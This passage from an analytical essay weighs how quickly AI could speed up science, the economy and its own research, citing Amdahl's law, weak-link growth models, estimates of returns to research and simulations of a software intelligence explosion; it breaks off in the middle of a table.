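- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.
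- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than we can.
- **People.** Laws, clinical trial rules and habits can delay an invention that already works.
- **The laws of physics.** Nothing travels faster than light, and every computation needs some energy.

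Most of these limits can loosen over time. An AI might develop a way to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals, or help design a faster system of clinical trials. Amodei therefore expects these limits to constrain AI at first, and expects AI to gradually find ways around many of them.

We can put a rough number on the problem with Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design that Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies to science. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

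1 / (1 − f + f/S)

If AI does 40 percent of the work 90 times as fast, the whole project gets done only about 65 percent faster. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't make it more than 67 percent faster, because the other 60 percent would take as long as before. By the same arithmetic, speeding up a project tenfold, as in the compressed century, requires AI to speed up more than 90 percent of the work.

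This seems hard to achieve in medicine, where human trials often take years. But the formula covers only how long one project takes, and scientists can run many projects at once. Suppose a treatment takes ten years to develop, including four years of trials that nobody can shorten. AI can then speed up its development at most 2.5 times. If AI also lets scientists run a hundred such projects in parallel, medicine as a whole could advance far more than 2.5 times as fast, though the first treatments would still take at least four years.

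Amodei relies on parallel work of this kind. He thinks more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He believes many of these discoveries don't depend on each other, and that a much larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. His evidence is that a few people make most of them, often with little money, and that some could have come much earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR for about 25 years before anyone realised it could be used to edit genes in general.

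This evidence is suggestive but biased by hindsight. We remember the neglected idea that became CRISPR but not the many others that would have led nowhere, and it takes experiments to tell them apart. Amodei also runs a company that sells AI. He acknowledges that his predictions, including the factor of ten, are guesses.

The physical limits also differ greatly between fields. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* models the speed-up in each field from the share of research tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them, and how severe the bottlenecks are. Software design needs no cell cultures or patients, so it could speed up much more than cancer research. Amodei's argument is therefore a much stronger reason to expect that transforming medicine would take years than to expect that AI itself would improve slowly, especially since he counts the years from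 when powerful AI already exists.

### Shorter loops and smarter researchers

People who expect the change to take months can accept most of what Amodei says about biology, because they think the decisive change happens inside computers before medicine or manufacturing catches up.

They can answer Ord by pointing out that companies don't need to train a model from scratch for every improvement. They can fine-tune an existing one, give it better tools or change how its copies work together. If one round of such changes takes two weeks and makes AI 30 percent more capable, AI would be about 900 times as capable after a year, or 26 rounds. A company with three-month rounds would need a 5.5-fold gain in every round to keep up.

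Repeating the 30 percent gain is difficult. If the quick changes give 30 percent once, then 15, then 7.5, they soon add little until the company trains a new model. Ord expects something like this for the shortest loops. But he also expects automation to shorten the longer loops substantially, so training may take less than today's three months during an intelligence explosion.

The reply to Trammell is that AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous. His limit is on how many researchers can usefully work at once, and he agrees that each AI researcher could also improve much more quickly than people can. Smarter researchers could need fewer steps that have to happen in order. If better judgement lets a team find something that works after five experiments in a row instead of twenty, the team finishes in a quarter of the time without extra researchers. Ord likewise regards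 models in which AI only becomes more efficient as something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on raising its own intelligence.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of improvement in AI. Efficiency is how much research a unit of computing power does on the tasks that AI can perform. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Better technology raises both, so people's share of the tasks keeps shrinking, though in this model it never reaches zero.

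By Amdahl's law, the work that people still have to do limits how much AI can speed up research. If people have to do 10 percent of the work at their usual speed, research can't go more than ten times as fast, however many copies of the AI there are. More efficient AI can get research closer to that limit, but raising it takes AI that is capable of doing more of the people's share. If their share falls to 1 percent, the limit rises to a hundred times.

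This is a good reply to anyone who treats today's bottlenecks as permanent, but it doesn't show that they would disappear within months. Smarter researchers still have to test their ideas, and we don't know how many experiments better judgement can replace. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each team gets in a fixed time. Repeating the test with smarter agents in teams of the same size would help to show how much intelligence can make up for the limits of adding more agents.

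## The view that the change takes decades

People who expect the change to take decades argue that capable AI transforms an economy only after people have built products around it, learned to use them and reorganised their work. Until then, they expect the tasks that AI can't do to hold back total output.

### From a model to a reorganised economy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for this view in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and expect it to have profound effects, but through the same slow process as earlier general-purpose technologies.

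In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay, Narayanan divides that process into four stages. Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with built-in AI. Individuals start to use the products, for example to make simple apps. Finally, organisations, laws and habits adapt.

Different obstacles slow each stage. A model that gets nine answers out of ten right may do well in tests and still be too unreliable to sell as a product that works unsupervised. Users need time to learn what a product is good for. Organisations have to change jobs, contracts and rules, which often requires many people to agree. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century despite the enormous cost of not modernising.

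As with medical trials, making the early stages instantaneous would save little time if the later ones took decades.

More capable AI could shorten the later stages too. A firm might need to reorganise much less for an agent that can learn a job the way a new employee does. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles are regulations and institutions, which a better model doesn't remove. They also find that AI often speeds up work that earlier technologies had already made fast enough not to delay anything else. And in fields such as law, competition can absorb the gains, because neither side in a lawsuit is better off if both produce twice as many documents.

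They expanded on the argument in September 2025 in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology. They had previously attributed the feeling that AI is being adopted so fast to cognitive bias. They now think there is a real difference, because a company can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people at once, while people got home computers and internet connections gradually as prices fell. But they think this has made adoption only slightly faster, since having access to a tool is different from using it. Almost a year after "thinking" models first appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day.

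They said little about AI that improves itself because they thought its builders would still face bottlenecks that no improvement to its technical design could remove, and because they thought researchers were nowhere near achieving it. They admitted that if it happened, their other claims were more likely to be wrong. This part of their case is now less secure because, a year later, Cunningham and colleagues reported signs of a feedback loop in which AI improves itself, although they estimated that it was still too weak to sustain an acceleration.

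Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if AI improves rapidly, so they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. Benchmark scores are therefore a poor test of it. How intensively people use AI and how quickly firms reorganise around it would be better evidence. They decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, so "decades" describes how slow they expect the process to be, without giving a date.

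### Weak links

Economists also have an argument that doesn't depend on slow adoption. Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics and computers all arrived during that time without changing the long-run rate. Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the computer on your desk has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but you aren't 100 million times as productive.

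Jones thinks AI may well accelerate growth, but he expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. A weak link is a task that the rest of production can't do without. The idea comes from Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*.

How much a weak link matters depends on how easily other tasks can stand in for it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which people change the relative amounts of two things they use when the relative price changes by 1 percent. The standard formula for total output, Y, is

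Y = (Σ αᵢYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where Yᵢ is the output of task i and αᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to

Y = 1 / (Σ αᵢ/Yᵢ)

Suppose all tasks have equal weight and an output of 1, so total output is also 1. AI then makes 30 percent of the tasks infinitely productive, while the people and machines working on each of the other tasks stay the same. The automated tasks drop out of the sum, because 1 divided by infinity is zero, and total output rises by only 43 percent, to 1/0.7, or 1.43. If AI does the same for 90 percent of tasks, total output rises tenfold, to 1/0.1, or 10.

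Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the general result. If the automated tasks make up a share s of costs to begin with, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

| Share of costs automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 30% | 1.17 | 1.43 | 2.9 |
| 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

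Software is about 2 percent of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI that takes over all cognitive work, which they put at roughly a third of GDP. With their preferred σ of 0.3, output would rise by just under 19 percent.

These results depend heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti chose 0.3 partly because a review of many studies found an average of about 0.3 for substitution between capital and labour. Other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7, but Jones and Tonetti argue that all these figures are upper limits on substitution between tasks. The estimates come from economies where wages and machine prices changed by ordinary amounts, and nobody has observed how far people would rearrange production if a third of it became free. With a σ of 0.75, automating all cognitive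 work would make output 3.4 times as large.

The calculation also leaves out what happens to the workers AI replaces. In the 30 percent example, suppose people do all the work at first and are equally good at every task. If the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 43 percent more labour, and total output roughly doubles. In the 90 percent example, output rises a hundredfold. Programmers can't quickly become nurses or electricians, so much of this gain would come later, but it could be much larger than the gain in the table.

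### Baumol's cost disease

The same effect shows up in prices. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that live performances kept getting more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Performing a string quartet takes as many players and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago, but the players' wages have to keep up with wages in industries where productivity has risen. The activities that improve most slowly therefore take up a growing share of spending, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

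In an economy where σ is 0.5, making half the tasks ten times as productive, with the inputs to each task unchanged, raises total output by about 82 percent. The price of the improved tasks falls by 99 percent relative to the others, so even with ten times the output, their share of spending drops from 50 percent to about 9 percent. Further improvements in these tasks then add much less to total output. Doubling their productivity at the start would have raised it by a third, but doubling it from ten to twenty times the original level raises it by less than 5 percent.

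Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). They showed that an economy can keep automating without growing any faster, because the tasks that remain become ever more important. They also showed that growth could become explosive if AI automated all production of goods and ideas.

Computers seem to fit Baumol's pattern. The share of US business income that pays for information technology rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, according to Jones and Tonetti. The amount of computing grew enormously, but its price fell even faster.

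In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus looked for signs in economic data of an approaching singularity, meaning an explosion in economic growth. He reasoned that if computing could readily replace other inputs, productivity growth should be speeding up, and a rising share of income should be going to capital, especially computers and software. Most of his tests were negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

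Newer figures are mixed. The falling share of income that goes to computers supports Nordhaus's conclusion. But in Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's total share of income in private business rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023, and Nordhaus would expect a rise before a growth explosion. Capital's share can also rise for reasons unrelated to automation, such as weaker competition between firms.

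These tests might not give much warning either. In one of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, economies that eventually explode and economies that never do are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

### How much automation has contributed since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also try to measure how weak links have affected past growth. By their estimate, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and about 81 percent in 2023. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

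They then ask what would have happened if machines had improved just as quickly but had never taken over any new tasks after 1950. Total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and machines don't explain, would have grown at least 87 percent less between 1950 and 2023. Better machines for the same tasks would soon have stopped helping, because the tasks that people still did would have limited total output.

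The 87 percent figure is sensitive to its assumptions. The two economists asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how automated each one was in each decade. If automation went half as fast as the tool estimated, the gap of 3.6 points shrinks to 0.1. The lost share of growth also depends on σ, ranging from 57 percent if σ is 0.1 to 134 percent if it is 0.5. A share above 100 percent means productivity would have fallen. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its evidence that growth relied on automating new tasks is stronger than its evidence for any particular percentage.

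### Decades even in the fast case

Jones and Tonetti use these estimates to simulate future growth. Automation leads to more ideas, and these lead to more automation, so growth accelerates. The acceleration is very slow if machines keep improving at the pace they have in private business as a whole. Growth reaches 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant.

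They also simulate an economy where machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, when people are about 2.4 times as rich as they would be on the old trend. If machines can eventually do every task, income goes to infinity, but only shortly before 2060, about 40 years after the simulation starts.

This scenario starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual rate, so it doesn't describe today's economy. It also isn't an upper limit on how fast AI could develop, because the model uses a single process to automate both research and the production of goods. People who expect a software explosion think AI research could be fully automated years before childcare or construction, and the model doesn't allow for that.

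### The last tasks

The main reply to the weak-link argument is that the share of tasks AI can do won't stay at 30 or 90 percent. With a σ of 0.5 and fixed inputs, raising the share from 90 to 95 percent doubles output, and raising it to 97.5 percent doubles output again. If the share of tasks left to people halved every year, output would double every year until nothing was left to automate. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough.

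Jones and Tonetti agree that growth can explode once the last weak links are gone, but they expect this to take a long time because the last tasks are the hardest to automate. Their examples include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate business deal. They think people will probably still do some tasks like these for at least several decades. Jones similarly argues that growth can't accelerate much until the vast majority of weak links are gone.

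If people always had to do 5 percent of the tasks, even infinite productivity in the other 95 percent would multiply output only about 3.6 times, assuming a σ of 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. Even full automation of work might not remove every limit. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, points out that AI can't create more land or natural resources.

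But a limited gain can still come quickly. A 3.6-fold increase over 40 years is growth of about 3 percent a year. The same increase within five years would be growth of about 29 percent a year, close to the usual threshold for explosive growth. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, the transition takes decades because machines take over the remaining tasks at a pace based on past automation, an assumption their critics reject. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), for example, predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because its author expects automation to happen sooner.

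Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year since 1950. For automation alone to raise labour productivity by 30 percent a year, AI would have to take over about a sixth of the remaining tasks each year, roughly ten times the historical rate. That would be hard while many of those tasks require physical work as well as judgement, though it would be easier if capable robots became cheap.

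Even if weak links keep growth slow for decades, they could make AI dangerous much sooner. Producing something valuable requires every essential task to go well, but an attacker may need to break only one link. Jones gives the example of someone using AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, long before AI can run a kindergarten.

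## Does AI progress speed up or run down once AI does the research?

People do AI research almost entirely on computers, so it doesn't involve tasks such as childcare and electrical work, which could hold back the wider economy for decades. The three views therefore differ first on whether AI progress will keep speeding up once AI systems do this research, or slow down because improvements get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

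### More researchers against harder ideas

Economists usually approach this question with semi-endogenous growth theory, which began with Jones's 1995 model. In this theory, growth comes from research inside the economy, but ideas get harder to find, so technology can grow at a steady percentage rate only if research effort keeps growing. Until now, that has meant hiring more people, but better AI could supply the extra effort.

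*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy example to show the two possible outcomes. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers has quadrupled.

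Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued forever, infinitely many would fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if each doubling takes less than twice as much research as the one before.

The return to research (λ/β from the first section) is the number of times software doubles each time total research doubles. Fully automated research speeds up if this return is above 1 and runs down if it is below 1.

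We can estimate the return before AI does all the research, because people have been improving software for decades. In Jones's model, technology grows steadily when

λ × growth of research effort = β × growth of technology

so λ/β is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Duplicated work lowers λ and therefore the return. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson find that the median type has become about 28 percent more efficient a year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates have grown by about 7 percent a year. That gives a return of 4, though they warn readers not to trust this figure much.

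### Estimates of the return to research

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives more careful estimates, which much of the later literature relies on. The work was done at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

| Kind of software | Central estimate of the return |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 |
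| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether a set of logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of these to modern AI. Its 90 percent range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so it could be on either side of the threshold.

That range also leaves out the more basic problem of deciding whose work to count. Progress in computer chess could depend on the people who write the best chess programs or on everyone who works on game-playing software. Suppose, for illustration, that efficiency doubles every year. The return is 1.5 if we count a broad group of researchers that doubles every 18 months, but 0.67 if we count a narrow group that doubles every eight months.

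Progress can also come from outside the field. The efficiency of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, jumped in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks, and most of the research behind neural networks had nothing to do with chess. Computing power for experiments was also growing, so these estimates may overstate how much of the progress came from researchers. Erdil and colleagues admit that often no measure of research effort explains the data significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

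Eth and Davidson raise the vision estimate because it covers only the computing power needed to train a model. Developers also improve finished models by fine-tuning them and giving them better tools, and these gains multiply the gains from more efficient training. New software also lets AI do things it couldn't do before. Each of these could perhaps double the return, so their best guess is roughly 1 to 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a company with a fixed stock of chips, because its researchers couldn't keep running larger experiments.

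Other estimates are similar. Chan and colleagues cite a newer analysis with central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if returns stayed that high after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, AI would advance ten times as fast within about a year and a half. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and the economy, uses 1.25 but allows for about tenfold uncertainty in how quickly ideas get harder to find. Some of this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because *GATE* takes its figure from Erdil and colleagues, and Eth and Davidson start from work by the same organisation.

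A single return also doesn't separate making AI more efficient from making it capable of more research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates a return for each and shows that progress keeps accelerating only if both are above 1. Efficiency alone isn't enough because people still have to do some of the tasks, and neither is capability alone, because the company would have to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

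The central estimate of the return is 1.07 for efficiency (95 percent range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). The capability estimate relies on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and on an assumption about how many longer tasks there are. Both returns are high enough for progress to take off in 49 percent of the simulations. The result is near even mostly because published estimates of how fast AI is becoming more efficient differ by about a factor of ten. Progress never takes off in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, but does so in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

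### The loop as a chain of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback is today, while people and AI do research together. In their model, AI progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1

The second term is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1 percent more capable. Research effort here combines human work, AI work and the computing power for experiments. The third term is the percentage by which capability rises when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient.

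This restates the first section's threshold as the strength of the loop divided by 1 minus the direct effect of past progress. In that section's example, the ratio is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, which is again below 1. The two tests always agree if the direct effect is below 1. The advantage of the new version is that we can estimate the strength of the loop from growth rates.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year.

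For the third term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Each doubling of training compute has come with a gain of about 4.5 points. Treating each point as an equal step on a logarithmic scale gives an elasticity of 6.5. They assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in compute would.

The second term then has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent. A company needs algorithms about 15 percent better to gain one point. With a return of 1, it then needs about 15 percent more research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. If the extra point supplies that much effort, AI progress can keep its pace without more people or chips, and if it supplies more, progress accelerates.

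Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. By this estimate, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 percent more productive.

To estimate how large the effect has been, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In early 2025 it wasn't clear that AI made engineers more productive at all, but in a survey Anthropic published in 2026 with its Claude Mythos Preview model, its staff reported a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is a factor of 4^(1/16) per point, or a gain of about 9 percent. Reaching 15 percent per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

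### Why the 9 percent is uncertain

The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it is the staff's own estimate of how much AI helps them. Technical workers surveyed by METR in 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would be only about 4 percent per point.

The survey also asked about people's work, which is only part of research effort. If people's work accounts for a third of that effort and experiments for the rest, making people four times as productive multiplies total effort by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6, an increase of only 3 percent per point.

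However, the 9 percent is an average over more than a year of progress, and the latest models may add much more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points would have added about 19 percent, which is above the threshold.

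The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold a year, for small training runs, to tenfold, for all software improvements together. If research effort still grows threefold a year, the slowest estimate raises the threshold from 15 percent per point to about 42 percent. The fastest lowers it to about 7 percent, so even the 9 percent would be enough.

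Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, but that it seems to be getting stronger and could reach that point soon. Chan and colleagues also think AI is approaching the threshold, but they cite this calculation, so their view isn't independent support for it.

### How an acceleration could end

AI might pass the threshold and later fall back below it. One reason is that it may improve only some of the software that matters. Suppose a company spends half its training computation on one process and half on another, and AI makes the first a hundred times as efficient. The total computation needed falls by just under half, and further improvements to that process save almost nothing until AI can also improve the other one. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

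METR saw a similar pattern when it had agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first but had almost stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars. That result comes from a single run, though, so it is weak evidence of where newer agents would stall.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same balance with a "recursive reproduction number", which works much like k in Yudkowsky's example of the nuclear reactor:

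R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If a is 2, half the benefit survives and σ is 0.8, then R = (2 × 0.5) / 0.8 = 1.25, and each gain leads to a larger one in the next round. If people have no time to check most AI-written code, χ falls, and R can drop below 1 even though the AI is just as capable.

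In Burtsev's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress without changing R, so rapidly rising benchmark scores don't show that AI progress is feeding itself. Steadily rising scores don't rule it out either, because the acceleration is hard to notice at first when R is only slightly above 1.

As researchers use up the opportunities in one approach to AI, σ rises, and R can fall below 1 again until someone finds a new approach. Companies can also push each other's R above 1. If two similar companies each have an R of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from each other's ideas and tools, their combined R is 1.1, so they would accelerate together even though neither would alone. Burtsev's numerical scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, so the model is more useful for deciding what to measure than for estimating dates.

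### What would follow from full automation

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, simulates what happens after AI takes over all AI research. It assumes that a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. It also assumes that the company's stock of chips is fixed and that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe. The results depend mainly on three numbers.

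Davidson and Houlden assume that software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. This is much less than the 900-fold increase in the company's research labour because the AI copies duplicate some of each other's work and share the same computing power for experiments. In a simple version of the model, having 30 times as many researchers makes progress 2.8 times as fast, and having them think 30 times as fast multiplies this by another 5.5, for a total of about 15. They chose a lower median to be cautious and because weaker AI would already have found many of the easy improvements.

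**The return to research.** They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, which they reach by adjusting Epoch's estimate for computer vision:

| Adjustment | Return after it |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Cheaper training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve finished models | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't move on to ever larger systems | 1.7 |
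| Software gets closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

Most of these adjustments are rough judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. The first doubles the return, a compromise between the factor of about 1.7 suggested by small machine learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. With 1.7, the same steps would give a result of about 1.0, which is the threshold.

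**Distance to the limits of software.** They assume that AI could still become between a million and 10 million billion times as efficient, which is 6 to 16 factors of ten. The first 2 to 6 of these would make AI learn as efficiently as a person, and the other 4 to 10 would take it beyond that. These are the least certain numbers in the model. The largest past improvement they cite is about a hundredfold.

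The simulation repeatedly doubles the quality of software. The return determines how long each doubling takes compared with the last, and it falls steadily to zero at the limit. Davidson and Houlden measure the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, counting both better software and more computing power.

| Amount of progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
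| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

These are chances of rapid progress if AI can fully automate its own research. They are not estimates of how likely full automation is or when it will come.

The 60 percent figure depends more on the initial speed-up than on runaway feedback. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounts for half of recent AI progress. If software progress became eight times as fast and stayed at that speed, a year would bring eight years' worth of software progress, or four years' worth of AI progress. With the median return of 1.2, each doubling at first takes only about 3 percent less time than the one before. The acceleration ends when the return falls to 1, a sixth of the way to the limit.

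Getting ten years of progress in one year is harder, because software would have to improve 20 times as fast as it has recently, averaged over the year. Davidson and Houlden think this is plausible only if the return stays high and the limits are far away. In a version where automation arrives gradually, the chance rises to 32 percent, probably because that version starts with a higher return and more distant limits. Requiring the company to train each new generation from scratch barely changes the results, because it can use some of its efficiency gains to speed up training.

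Davidson and Houlden don't expect 30 years of progress in one year unless AI finds a fundamentally new approach or software can improve far more than they assume. Their results give little support for the idea of a transition that takes days. But their model extrapolates smooth trends, so we can't use it to estimate how likely AI is to find a fundamentally new approach.

### A large speed-up below the threshold

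Progress could become much faster even if the return is below 1. The initial jump depends on how much research labour automation adds, and the return determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months. In one of their examples, automation cuts this to one month. If the return is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, so the first five take about 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still becomes 32 times as efficient in those 300 days, compared with about three times at the old pace. With a return of 3, the same five doublings would take about 73 days, and later ones would be faster still.

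Those who expect AI research to run down and those who expect it to leap ahead could therefore both be right. A return below 1 would count against a self-sustaining explosion, but it wouldn't rule out a year of extremely rapid progress once AI can do all the work of AI researchers.

### What to measure

Most of the missing data are inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how much computing power they use to train their models, which would show how fast algorithms are improving. They also ask how research spending is split between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and found no data on what companies spend running those systems. With both sets of numbers, economists could estimate the return to research for leading AI systems instead of relying on an estimate from computer vision. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider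 requiring companies to report this kind of information.

The growth rate of efficiency may be the most valuable of these numbers to know. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that knowing it would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the model's other inputs would remove only 24 percent.

It is harder to measure how much a more capable model adds to research. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial in which a company gives some of its research teams the newest model and others the previous one, with the same computing power for experiments, and compares their progress. If the new model scored two points more on Epoch's index, the teams using it would have to be about 32 percent more productive to meet the threshold of 15 percent per point. The company could repeat the trial with each new model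 to see whether the gain per point is rising.

How far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power is also unknown. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an easy way to estimate this is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

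## Can AI research accelerate without more chips, experiments and data?

Most estimates of the return to research come from years when AI companies were buying more chips as well as hiring more people. In a pure software loop, the number of AI researchers grows but the stock of chips doesn't. Whether progress could still accelerate depends on how much of past improvement came from thinking rather than from experiments, larger training runs and better data.

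### What AI companies use their chips for

AI companies split their computing power between research and development (R&D) and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D computing in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers.

Within R&D, the final training run produces the model a company releases. Before that, researchers generate artificial training data, train smaller models to test ideas, and train models that the company never releases. Companies also use a growing amount of computing power to run AI agents that help with research.

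*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how three companies split that spending between final training runs and other R&D. Two of the companies had just published their accounts to sell shares.

| Company | Period | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
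| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These figures are shares of spending. Experiments account for a smaller share of calculations than of spending because they leave chips idle more often. MiniMax's figure also depends on a rough estimate for its video models, and falls to about 12 percent without them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, even though they can copy ideas from the leading companies.

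We know least about the computing power that runs AI researchers. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of computing power going to internal coding agents rose 100-fold in six months. The share can't exceed 100 percent now, so it was at most 1 percent six months earlier. OpenAI doesn't give the current share and cautions that heavier use doesn't by itself measure research progress.

### When extra researchers stop helping

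A million AI researchers could produce a huge number of ideas, but they would need chips to test them. If thinking and experiments are strong complements, so that neither is much use without more of the other, adding a million researchers without adding chips would achieve little.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, from the weak-link argument can also measure how easily thinking can replace computing power for experiments. The table uses the same formula as before, weights the two inputs equally and keeps the computing power for experiments fixed. It ignores the separate problem of dividing research among so many workers.

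| σ | Research effort with 2 times the researchers | With 100 times | With a million times |
|---|---|---|---|
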